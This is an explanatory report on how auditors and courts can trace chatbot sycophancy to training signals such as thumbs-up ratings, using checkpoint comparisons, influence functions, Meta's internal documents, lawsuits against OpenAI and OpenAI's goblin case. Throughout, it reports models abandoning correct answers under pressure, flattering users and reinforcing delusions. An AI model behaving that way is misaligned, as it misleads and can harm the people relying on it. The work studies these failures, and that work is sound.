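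A university can run removal tests on small models. Blank and colleagues trained at least thirty variants of models with seven or eight billion parameters. A company could start the same way and repeat the test at full size if the small models showed an effect. It shouldn't rely on the small models alone, because Blank and colleagues caution that their findings may not fully explain sycophancy in larger models. Any of these tests requires the checkpoint from just before the metric was added to training, along with the data and settings used afterward. A company that has deleted them can no longer run the test on the chatbot in question.

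## Tracing a trait to its training data

Comparing checkpoints can show that a trait appeared during preference training, but not which of 250,000 preference pairs caused it. Some researchers therefore start from the data. They reason that a model learns only from its examples and the labels or scores attached to them, so any learned trait must have a source there. If thumbs-up ratings made a chatbot flatter people, the company's data should include flattering replies that users rated thumbs-up. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers mostly train on a single reward number, so they have little idea what models learn from their data.

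### What a provenance record should contain

An auditor can follow this approach only if the company recorded where its data came from. Suppose a company reuses conversations with its language-tutoring chatbot for preference training. A useful record for one pair of replies might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Source of the prompt | A user's message, March 2026 |
| Model that wrote each reply | Version 7 (preferred), version 6 (rejected) |
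| System prompt | "Friendly tutor", second revision |
| Who or what chose between them | The user, by clicking thumbs-up |
| Filters the pair passed | Conversation longer than 20 minutes |
| Product metrics involved | Thumbs-up rate, length of conversation |
| Use in training | Preference training of version 8 |

The company should also keep a sample of the replies its filters removed. If 15 percent of the replies that passed flatter the user, an auditor can't tell whether the filters favored flattery without knowing the rate among the removed ones.

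Which model wrote a response in the training data can matter more than anything in its text. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* investigated why Olmo 2 had started to comply with some harmful requests during preference training. Twenty models had written the responses in its preference data, and leaving out those from the four worst models reduced the behavior by 84 percent.

Reward models are also sensitive to who wrote a response. For *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a small reward model on 25 random subsets of each of two datasets. They compared how well it predicted a person's choice with and without that choice in its training data. In the dataset with responses from 21 models, the identity of the model that wrote a response was the strongest predictor of the reward model's performance. In the other, the reward models memorized choices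 by a group of people, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. So the record should identify the raters too, at least by group.

Public datasets often lack these details. Tülu 3's preference data isn't labeled with the model that wrote each response, so Blank and colleagues couldn't work out how sycophantic those models were.

### Searching for the trait

The simplest way to use the training data is to search it for the trait. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee investigated why a model kept telling people that their feelings were valid, and found that roughly 50 of its 25,000 training examples, or about 0.2 percent, combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings". For traits without a fixed vocabulary, a language model can read and score every example. Companies sometimes find the source of a trait in their data. According to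 *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Anthropic discovered that certain datasets had caused Claude to present details from fictional stories about misaligned AI as real information.

Searching the training data works best for a trait with distinctive words, like a habit of mentioning goblins. With preference data, the auditor also has to check whether raters chose or rejected the replies that show the trait. If she finds 50 flattering replies and the raters rejected 45 of them, the labels discourage flattery.

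### Describing what raters preferred

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe the differences between preferred and rejected responses without choosing the traits in advance. Their method has three steps:

1. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder breaks down the difference between the two responses in each pair into a few recurring features. It learns 32 features per dataset, about four of which apply to any one pair.
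2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in plain words. A second model checks the description on new pairs, and the program drops descriptions that don't fit.
3. A regression estimates how each feature affects the chance that a response wins.

The regression is

$$\Pr(\text{first response wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

where *z_j* is how much more of feature *j* the first response has, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ is the function that turns a score into a probability. Including ℓ keeps length from passing for something else. For example, suppose replies with praise win 62 percent of comparisons, but only 54 percent against plain replies of the same length. Length then explains 8 of the 12 points of their advantage.

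The method showed that preferences differed between datasets. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' replies and vote for one, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In a dataset called Community Alignment, framing things optimistically and leaving out criticism raised it by 12 points, whereas Reddit users favored responses with a critical stance. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) also found that raters favored politeness in two of its three datasets, but arena voters were almost indifferent to it. An auditor could run the same comparison on a company's thumbs-up data and its paid annotators' choices.

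Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure these features caused people's choices. They also tested how the refusal votes affected training. A reward model trained on LMArena's data picked the right response on 8.9 percent of safety questions, compared with 25 percent for guessing. After they reversed the labels on 1,000 pairs in which voters had voted against a refusal, its accuracy rose to 46.2 percent.

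### Estimating the influence of each example

The third method estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. The usual tool is an influence function. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, write it as

$$\mathcal{I}(z_i) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z_i, \theta)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters and *f* is a measure of the trait, such as the log probability of a flattering reply. *L* is the loss on example *z_i*, and each ∇ is a gradient, a list of how much a quantity changes with each parameter. *H*, the Hessian, is the curvature of the total training loss, which determines how far the parameters move when one example gets more weight. If the score is positive, giving the example more weight should strengthen the trait. With *N* examples, removing one should change *f* by about −𝓘/*N*.

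Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, its rate of flattery. It learns from ten examples by minimizing the average of (θ − *z*)²/2, where *z* is 1 for a flattering example and 0 for a plain one. If two of the examples are flattering, θ settles at 0.2. Since *f* is θ, its gradient is 1, and *H* is also 1. A flattering example's loss has a gradient of 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so its influence is 0.8. The formula predicts that removing it would lower the rate by 0.08, to 0.12. Retraining on the other nine gives 1/9, or about 0.11, which is close to the estimate.

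In a real model, the gradient has one entry for each parameter. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) made the calculation feasible for models with up to 52 billion parameters, but storing the gradients for reuse remained a problem. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) compresses one example's gradient in a 32-billion-parameter model from 62.4 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes. The gradients for 250,000 examples then take up 29 gigabytes, plus some shared files, instead of nearly 16 million gigabytes, and processing them takes about 17 hours on one processor. This makes the method practical for the later stages of training.

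The scores may be inaccurate. The formula assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. It also estimates the effect of one example at a time, and removing one of a thousand flattering examples may change almost nothing even if together they taught the trait. Heo and colleagues compared their scores with actual retraining only on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, because retraining the larger models would have taken too much compute.

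Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a more direct check, also on GPT-2-type models. They trained models with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact, so they knew which examples had taught it. Examples with high influence scores were relevant on average but didn't always contain the construction or fact. An example can get a high score because it shares some other feature with the output. *Concept Influence* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by measuring influence on the model's internal representation of a trait instead of on a single output.

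A thumbs-up affects the chatbot through a reward model, so tracing a trait back to that feedback may require going through the reward model. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) look for a small set of past comparisons whose weighted combination resembles the unwanted reply in the reward model's internal representation. They then make the reward model unlearn those comparisons.

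### Does removing the flagged data remove the trait?

If the flagged examples taught the trait, retraining without them should weaken it more than removing the same number at random. Luo and colleagues tested this on four models' tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They either deleted the 2.5 percent of fine-tuning examples with the most extreme influence scores or doubled their weight. The effects were weak, and some went in the wrong direction. But when they kept the prompts and rewrote the responses to decline to answer, the tendency grew much more than when they rewrote random examples. Influence scores can therefore help identify which examples to rewrite to change a model's behavior, even when they don't show which examples produced its present behavior.

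Rosser and Lee tested seven behaviors and several ways of flagging data, including influence functions and an AI judge. Removing the top 10 percent of flagged examples had a clear effect only on refusals. For the other behaviors, it mostly did no better than removing a random 10 percent, and the model still told people that their feelings were valid. Removing all bold type from the training examples didn't make the model use bold in fewer answers either.

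The researchers suspect that the model had already learned many of these habits before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning only made it act like an assistant more consistently. Training only on coding problems also produced the habits, though some were weaker and refusals didn't increase. However, the researchers used a low-compute form of fine-tuning on about 1 percent of the usual data, so the results might differ in a full-scale run.

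The methods did better when the researchers added the cause to the training data themselves. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and the resulting model misbehaved in 18.7 percent of its answers. Removing the 6,000 examples that the AI judge rated worst reduced that rate to zero. Removing the 6,000 with the highest influence scores reduced it only to 12.2 percent, slightly better than the 13.9 percent from random removal.

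Goodfire had more success with data that nobody had planted. Its method measures how activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes text, changed for the model's replies over preference training. It then looks for preference pairs whose preferred and rejected responses differ in the same direction. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs out of 378,000 cut compliance with the harmful requests by 63 percent, and swapping their labels cut it by 78 percent. Scoring all the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for an AI judge.

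These successes with ordinary data, like Movva and colleagues' reversed labels, all involve refusing requests. A refusal is obvious in the text, and in many pairs one response refuses while the other complies. Flattery is usually a matter of degree, so it may be harder to filter.

### Sycophancy from data that looks neutral

Blank and colleagues tried Goodfire's method on Olmo 3's sycophancy. They removed up to 60,000 of the model's roughly 260,000 preference pairs, but it abandoned correct answers about as often as before.

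An earlier search of the data had found that only 4 percent of the pairs came from conversations with more than one turn, and that a user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs. None of those 11 showed a model giving in to a user who was wrong. An AI judge then read every pair and found that 5.9 percent of preferred responses agreed with the user's stance, compared with 6.4 percent of rejected ones. When only one of the two responses endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one just 11 percent of the time. Judging by the text and labels, this data should have made the model slightly less sycophantic, but the checkpoints showed that its rate of abandoning correct answers rose from 12.5 to 31.6 percent.

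Their explanation is that the sycophancy came from the models that wrote the responses. In the pairs that always favored a large model over a small one, the two were Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. (The numbers give the parameters in billions.) When users challenge them, the large model abandons 13.6 percent of its correct answers and the small one 0.6 percent. The reward that best explains such labels is

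$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

where *p_C* and *p_R* are the probabilities that the preferred and rejected writers would produce response *y*. Training on this reward pushes the new model toward whatever distinguishes the first writer from the second. That includes how they respond to a challenge, even if no pair contains one.

To test this, they had nine models from three families write new responses to the same prompts and trained 15 students on different pairings. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76 percent of the variation among the students. Here are six of the pairings:

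| Preferred writer (its own rate) | Rejected writer (its own rate) | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 15.8% |
| Olmo 2 7B (46.4%) | Olmo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| Olmo 2 32B (27.1%) | Olmo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

In the second row, the student is far more sycophantic than either writer. It seems to have learned the direction of the difference between them and extrapolated.

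The more sycophantic writer was usually also the larger one, so students might be learning something else about large models. The Olmo 2 pairings help test this because the smaller model is the more sycophantic of the two. Preferring it raised the student's sycophancy rate above the starting 12.5 percent, and preferring the larger one lowered the rate slightly. But in the last row, preferring Qwen3-4B cut the student's rate by about half, even though it is slightly more sycophantic than Qwen3-14B. The writers' sycophancy probably explains much of the effect, and their size or ability probably explains some of the rest.

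Other experiments support the main finding. Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts but had the two original Qwen3 models write the responses. The student then abandoned 27 percent of its correct answers, compared with 7 percent for the official version at the same stage, so the prompts weren't the cause. Six other training methods that contrast preferred and rejected responses produced rates between 32 and 45 percent. Training the student only to imitate the preferred responses produced a rate of 21 percent, so the same text can produce more or less sycophancy depending on the training method.

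They also found out why filtering failed. Training on 10,000 random pairs from the two Qwen3 models raised the rate to only 14.3 percent, but training on 75,000 raised it to 31.1 percent, about as much as the full dataset did. If nearly every pair contributes a little, removing the worst 60,000 still leaves more than enough to teach the trait.

An auditor who searches a dataset for sycophancy and finds none can't rule out the dataset as the source. A fixed rule labeled the pairs from the two Qwen3 models, so nobody had preferred sycophancy, but it still spread as a by-product.

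A product metric might have the same effect, though these experiments didn't involve user ratings. Suppose people give version 7 of a chatbot more thumbs-ups than version 6 because it explains grammar better, but version 7 is also more sycophantic. If the company trains version 8 on those ratings, version 8 could pick up the sycophancy too, and the metric would have helped cause it even though no user rewarded it.

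The provenance record allows a quick check for this risk. Suppose version 7 abandons 30 percent of its correct answers when challenged and version 6 abandons 10 percent. If version 7 wrote 80 percent of the preferred replies and 20 percent of the rejected ones, and version 6 wrote the rest, the weighted average abandonment rate is 26 percent for the preferred replies and 14 percent for the rejected ones. A gap that large would justify a removal test.

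### When one model trains the next

A metric can also disappear from the record when companies train new models on the outputs of old ones. Suppose thumbs-up ratings made version 7 sycophantic, and the company then stopped using them. To train version 8, it has version 7 write the preferred responses and an older, blunter model write the rejected ones. The record for version 8 would accurately list no product metric, even though its sycophancy came from the thumbs-up ratings. A model trained this way can even end up more sycophantic than the models that wrote its data.

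Such chains are common among open models. Olmo 3 was trained on responses from Qwen3 models and, according to Rosser and Lee, on data from Tülu 3, which was used both late in pretraining and in fine-tuning.

To make it possible to trace a metric used to train an earlier model, the record for each example should link to the training record of the model that wrote it, and the company should keep that model so that auditors can test it. If a company's version 7 wrote examples used to train its version 8, an auditor could then have a copy of version 7 trained without thumbs-up ratings, use it to generate the responses again, and retrain version 8 on them. If another company's model wrote the examples, the auditor can usually measure how sycophantic that model is, but she needs that company's records to find out why.

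## Internal documents, and the view that knowledge matters more than origin

A complete training record can show that a chatbot was trained on thumbs-up ratings without showing why the company used them. People tend to give their reasons in memos, launch reviews and messages to colleagues, so many investigators regard these as the best evidence of what a company was optimizing. According to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for documents on how it keeps users engaged, among other things.

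Some critics go further and argue that it hardly matters how a trait arose if the company knew it was harmful and kept it. Suppose a chatbot starts agreeing with users' delusions because of an unlucky random seed. In March a safety researcher tells the executives, who could restore the previous version in a day. They leave the chatbot as it is until September. The trait began as an accident, but the executives chose to expose users to it for six months.

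An auditor who wants to know what a company was optimizing will look for documents that give targets and reasons. If she cares more about what the company knew, she will look for warnings, their dates and their recipients. Lawsuits over social media have relied on both kinds of document.

### What Meta's documents showed

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), gave journalists a large collection of internal documents. A few of them tied a metric to an effect. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of *The Washington Post* described the clearest case in *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (2021). Facebook ranked posts partly by the reactions it expected them to get, and from 2017 it counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. In 2019 its data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation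 and toxic content. The company cut the weight of the angry face to zero in 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before.

The 2019 finding was a correlation, so it showed that the ranking selected toxic posts but not which of their features it favored. The later change comes close to a removal test, because the effect shrank when the company removed the metric. Merrill and Oremus also found an early message in which an employee warned that favoring controversial posts might let in more spam and clickbait. The message shows that someone at the company foresaw the problem, but it doesn't show what the ranking did.

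Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of *The Wall Street Journal* reported on another internal document in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021). In 2018 Facebook had begun ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions", a score based on likes, comments, reshares and similar responses. Staff later proposed removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. In 2020, after a meeting with Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, a manager wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the change, but that the company wouldn't launch it if it materially hurt the score.

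The note records a rule that allowed a fix to be blocked because of a metric, whether or not the metric had caused the problem. An auditor could hardly learn this from a reward probe or a checkpoint. Knowledge and origin are therefore less separate than they seem. If a company keeps a harmful trait because removing it would lower a metric, the metric has helped select the trait through a launch decision, even if the trait first appeared by chance.

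Other documents showed only that people at the company knew of possible harm. A 2019 slide about Instagram, which *The Wall Street Journal* also reported on in 2021, contained the sentence "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. The figure was also based on the girls' own views of what had affected them. On either reading, the slide doesn't connect the harm to engagement ranking.

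Project Mercury is a harder case. Horwitz, by then at Reuters, described it in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). According to the filings, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project. The plaintiffs allege that it buried the result, while Meta says the study's method was flawed. If the study was sound, it showed that using Facebook affected people's mood, which could be true even if Facebook had never used engagement to rank posts.

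### A settlement without a finding

The states' federal case against Meta went to trial on August 18, 2026. According to the California Attorney General's summary, the states alleged that Meta had designed features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers and had misled the public about the risks. Eight days after the trial began, the two sides announced a settlement, which still needed a court's approval. Ortutay, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion.

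Virginia's attorney general said that day that Meta had "intentionally deceived the public", according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states*. But Meta denied wrongdoing, according to The Star's *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children* (2026), and the settlement ended the trial before a verdict. Newsday reported that the settlement covered 48 states. New Mexico had already won its own case at trial, and Florida's attorney general thought the terms were too weak. Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

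The settlement is therefore good evidence that such claims can cost a company a great deal, but not that an engagement metric caused any particular feature. Its terms don't depend on why Meta designed its apps as it did, because they reduce teenagers' exposure to the apps in any case. Meta (2026) announced daily time limits that teenagers can't turn off, default blocks at night, muted notifications during school hours and new parental controls.

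The comparison with chatbots is also imperfect. Engineers write notification code on purpose, and there is usually a document explaining what they hoped it would do. Training, however, can make a chatbot flatter users without anyone programming it to or noticing. Facebook's ranking weights are a closer match, because the company chose the weights and the ranking then promoted toxic posts that nobody had asked for.

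### What the states allege about ChatGPT

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in state court. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states have the same lawyers and that their complaints share long passages. An auditor shouldn't count them as eight independent investigations.

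The eight states suing OpenAI mainly accuse it of making unfounded claims about ChatGPT's safety, and they use sycophancy mostly as evidence of motive. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states argue that some OpenAI models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion show the company working to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent. People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable, which encouraged users to trust it and spend more time with it. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports the states' argument that OpenAI abuses this trust when ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps users plan attacks. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports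 Arizona's additional claim that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from telling their parents.

The states' unproven allegations amount to two claims, that engagement selected for sycophancy and that OpenAI wanted this to happen. Sycophancy alone doesn't prove either claim, since Olmo 3 became more sycophantic without any ratings from a product's users.

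The states also cite whistleblowers and other insiders to argue that OpenAI should have known about the dangers and that it tested its models too little before release. That argument could succeed even if ChatGPT's sycophancy turned out to be an accident.

Florida had already sued in June, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) shows what a state can assert before it has a company's records. Florida vouches for its account of what OpenAI and its executives said in public. It makes every other allegation "upon information and belief", which lawyers use for things they believe but can't yet prove. These allegations include the ones that matter most here. For example, Florida alleges that Sam Altman, the chief executive, personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production, and that the chatbot's memory of past conversations, which was on by default, drew users into engaging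 further.

Florida offers a commercial explanation for sycophancy. It alleges that ChatGPT keeps conversations going by agreeing with users because longer conversations generate more data and make people more likely to subscribe (Miami Herald, 2026). This is plausible, and OpenAI could test much of it with its own records. An A/B test could show whether a more agreeable version lengthens conversations and whether its users subscribe more often. If it did show both, an auditor would still have to check whether this benefit influenced training or a launch.

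The complaint also quotes a few private writings, including a diary entry in which Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, wrote "maybe we should just flip to a for-profit". Florida dates the planning behind it to 2017, five years before ChatGPT existed. The entry is evidence of an interest in making money, but it has no bearing on whether a reward favored flattery.

According to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026), Florida alleges that OpenAI's own documents had contained warnings since at least 2023 that the model could coach people in committing crimes, and that Altman overruled the safety staff. If true, this would be important evidence in a case about help with crimes, but it would show little about what OpenAI knew of sycophancy. An auditor should therefore check whether each warning concerns the trait being investigated.

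Florida also cites an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no", as PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often "yes" was the right answer. Florida also quotes OpenAI's public admission in April 2025 that GPT-4o had become sycophantic. This is much better evidence, because it proves that the company knew about the trait by then, though not that it had designed it.

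OpenAI responded to the eight suits by pointing to its "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and said that no system can be perfect. It also told Levy that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. But an average can hide a troubled minority. If 95 percent of teenagers spent 8 minutes a day and the other 5 percent spent two hours, the average would still be under 14 minutes. OpenAI's response also did not address why ChatGPT was agreeable.

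### Which legal claims depend on origin

A lawsuit over a chatbot can involve both whether a metric caused a trait in the chatbot and whether that trait caused an injury. Plaintiffs seeking damages for an injury generally have to prove that the trait caused it, but they seldom have to prove what caused the trait.

Plaintiffs often bring several claims over the same events. In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a private suit over a death, the claims include defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, as well as unfair competition. The details vary by state, but the usual theories compare roughly as follows:

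| Legal theory | What the plaintiff mainly has to prove | Does the trait's origin have to be proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design (strict liability) | The design was unreasonably dangerous and caused the injury | No |
| Negligence | The company took less care than a reasonable company would have, and this caused the injury | Only if the alleged carelessness was the use of the metric |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a risk, and a proper warning would have prevented the injury | No |
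| Deceptive claims | A statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important | Only if the statement was about how the company trains or chooses its models |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | The company knew a statement was false and meant people to rely on it, and someone did so to their cost | Only if the statement was about how the company trains or chooses its models |

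Strict liability concerns the product more than the company's conduct, so internal messages matter less. But in many states the plaintiff has to show that a safer design was feasible, and evidence about the behavior's origin can help show this. If a company retrained its chatbot without thumbs-up data and got a model that was equally capable and flattered less, that model would be a safer design.

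Courts also have to decide whether a chatbot counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case against the maker of the companion chatbot Character.AI, a federal judge allowed product liability claims to proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Sycophancy is hard to classify under this distinction because it results from the chatbot's design but occurs entirely in what the chatbot says.

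Knowledge matters more in negligence. American courts sometimes use a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which treats a failure to take a precaution as negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose that delaying a launch for more tests costs $3 million, and the harm would cost $200 million. If a reasonable company would put the probability at 0.5 percent, the expected loss is $1 million and the company may launch. Then a safety team reports that the new model encourages delusions, and a reasonable estimate rises to 5 percent. The expected loss is now $10 million, so the company should delay. The report changes what the company should do, regardless of whether the trait came from a thumbs-up reward or a random seed.

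Claims of deception usually depend on what the company told the public. A state can try to show that ChatGPT was less safe than advertised without examining reward signals. The behavior's origin would become central if a state challenged a statement about training or goals, such as OpenAI's claim that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks. To test such a statement, an auditor would need the reward weights, the launch criteria and probably the messages in which managers discussed them.

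The eight states could therefore win on their main charge without proving that engagement shaped ChatGPT. The allegation that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to keep people talking needs much more evidence, and may matter most when a court considers the company's motives.

### How much a document can prove

Internal documents are much better evidence that a metric entered training or a launch decision, and why, than that it had the alleged effect. An engineer who writes "flattery is up because of the thumbs-up data" is recording a belief, which may rest on a removal test or only on the two things having happened in the same week. Nie and colleagues give two explanations for the failure of version 12 of Meta's characters. A lawyer who found only a message attributing the failure to emojis would have had the weaker one.

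A lack of documents is weak evidence too, because if a reward reinforced flattery without anyone noticing, nobody would have written about it. The stronger the case that the company never intended the trait, the less an auditor can learn from the company's messages about how the trait arose.

Lawyers also choose which documents to quote. Suppose that even at a blameless company, one message in 100,000 sounds like an admission when read alone. Five million messages would then include about 50 of these, more than enough to fill a complaint. An auditor should read the whole thread and ask how many documents the lawyers searched. The auditor should also find out whether the writer had any say over training, because a discussion among the people who set the reward weights is much stronger evidence than a joke from someone in marketing.

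A launch review written before a release shows what managers knew when they decided to release. An account written after a scandal, like OpenAI's explanations of its April 2025 update, can contain valuable technical detail, but its writers know how things turned out and may expect lawsuits. Some messages are also deleted. In 2023, a federal judge hearing Epic Games' antitrust suit against Google found that Google had let employees' chats be deleted automatically when it had a duty to preserve evidence.

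The view that knowledge matters more than origin has a different weakness. Any company with hundreds of millions of users will receive warnings about almost every trait of its chatbot, and some will prove correct by luck. A company should bear much blame for what it knew only if the warning was specific and credible, it reached someone who could act on it, and a reasonable fix was available. In the Facebook case, the data scientists' 2019 finding was more specific and credible than the employee's earlier worry about clickbait.

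If knowledge were all that mattered, companies would also have a reason to avoid research into harm. A company that never measured sycophancy would have no incriminating memos about it. Courts partly deal with this by considering what a company should have known as well as what it did know. But to apply that standard, a court must decide what a careful company would have found, which depends partly on where the trait came from.

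### Why origin still matters

A company that added user ratings to its reward in 2025 could have foreseen more flattery, because researchers had already reported that people often prefer responses that match their views. But a company that trained on Olmo 3's preference pairs could hardly have foreseen the result by reading the pairs. A court that ignored origin would treat the two companies the same way, at least until someone measured the trait.

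Origin also affects which remedies will work. If a thumbs-up reward causes the flattery, a court could order the company to remove that reward or reduce its weight. If the flattery came from pretraining or from another model's responses, that order would hardly reduce it, even if the company complied fully. Warnings and time limits would help in either case, but they would not remove the flattery.

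Penalties depend first on what the company knew. Florida's consumer protection law, for instance, allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. But a judge setting the amount might reasonably be harsher on a company that rewarded flattery because it brought in subscribers than on one that was slow to fix flattery that arose by accident.

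A state that wants the company to give up its profits from flattery also has to estimate them. Suppose an A/B test shows that a flattering version keeps 0.4 percentage points more of the company's 50 million subscribers, who each pay $20 a month. Those 200,000 extra subscribers would pay $24 million over six months. The state could attribute this money to flattery only if the two versions were otherwise the same.

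## The goblin case: a trait that was rewarded but not intended

A chatbot's habit can be an accident even if training rewarded it, though people who argue about a habit's origin often treat the two as opposites. "Accidental" can mean that nobody wanted the habit or that no reward favored it, and the first doesn't imply the second. In the clearest public example, a harmless one, ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins in late 2025 and early 2026. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the habit to a reward.

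### How OpenAI traced the habit

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI didn't find these increases alarming. The timing suggested that they came from the new model, but didn't show what in the model had changed.

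A few months later, mentions jumped again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked for the source. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, each with its own system prompt. The prompt for the Nerdy personality described a playful mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language." Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

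OpenAI reasoned that a fashion picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. That is a fair inference, but it doesn't yet implicate a reward, because a playful prompt can draw playful words from a model that was never rewarded for them. The growth over time is more informative. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives most of the figures from an OpenAI chart comparing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4, and Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) adds the one for the Cynical personality:

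| Personality | Change in mentions of "goblin" |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Cynical | +453% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | Slight fall or little change |

Between the two models, goblin mentions became about 40 times as common under the Nerdy personality and 1.6 times as common under the default one. If the default personality is typical of all other traffic, the ratio of Nerdy's rate to the rate elsewhere grew about 24-fold. A Nerdy response from GPT-5.2 would therefore have been only about three times as likely as any other to mention a goblin. This estimate is rough, and it assumes that the chart shows rates and that OpenAI kept the same Nerdy prompt throughout. But it suggests that the prompt explains the threefold difference in GPT-5.2 and that some change in the model explains the growth after that.

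OpenAI suspected that the goblin mentions came from training the model to follow personality instructions. Using Codex, its coding agent, it collected reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and compared their rewards with those of outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

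OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited, but a figure of 76.2 percent requires at least 21, with 16 favoring creature words. If each dataset were equally likely to favor creature words or not, 16 or more of 21 would favor them about once in 75 tries. This would be weaker evidence if OpenAI had checked dozens of signals and reported the most striking one. However, the concentration of goblins under Nerdy had already pointed to this reward, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

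The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was in use, so it didn't explain why goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion. It inferred that the habit had spread from Nerdy training to other prompts. This is plausible because if training raises a rare word's log probability by the same amount under every prompt, the word's frequency grows by about the same factor under each.

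OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. This suggests how the habit could outlast its reward, since a model that mentions goblins can write training examples that teach its successor to do the same. Goblin mentions rose again in GPT-5.5 even though it never had a Nerdy personality, so the Nerdy prompt can't have caused them in that model.

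### Gaps in the published evidence

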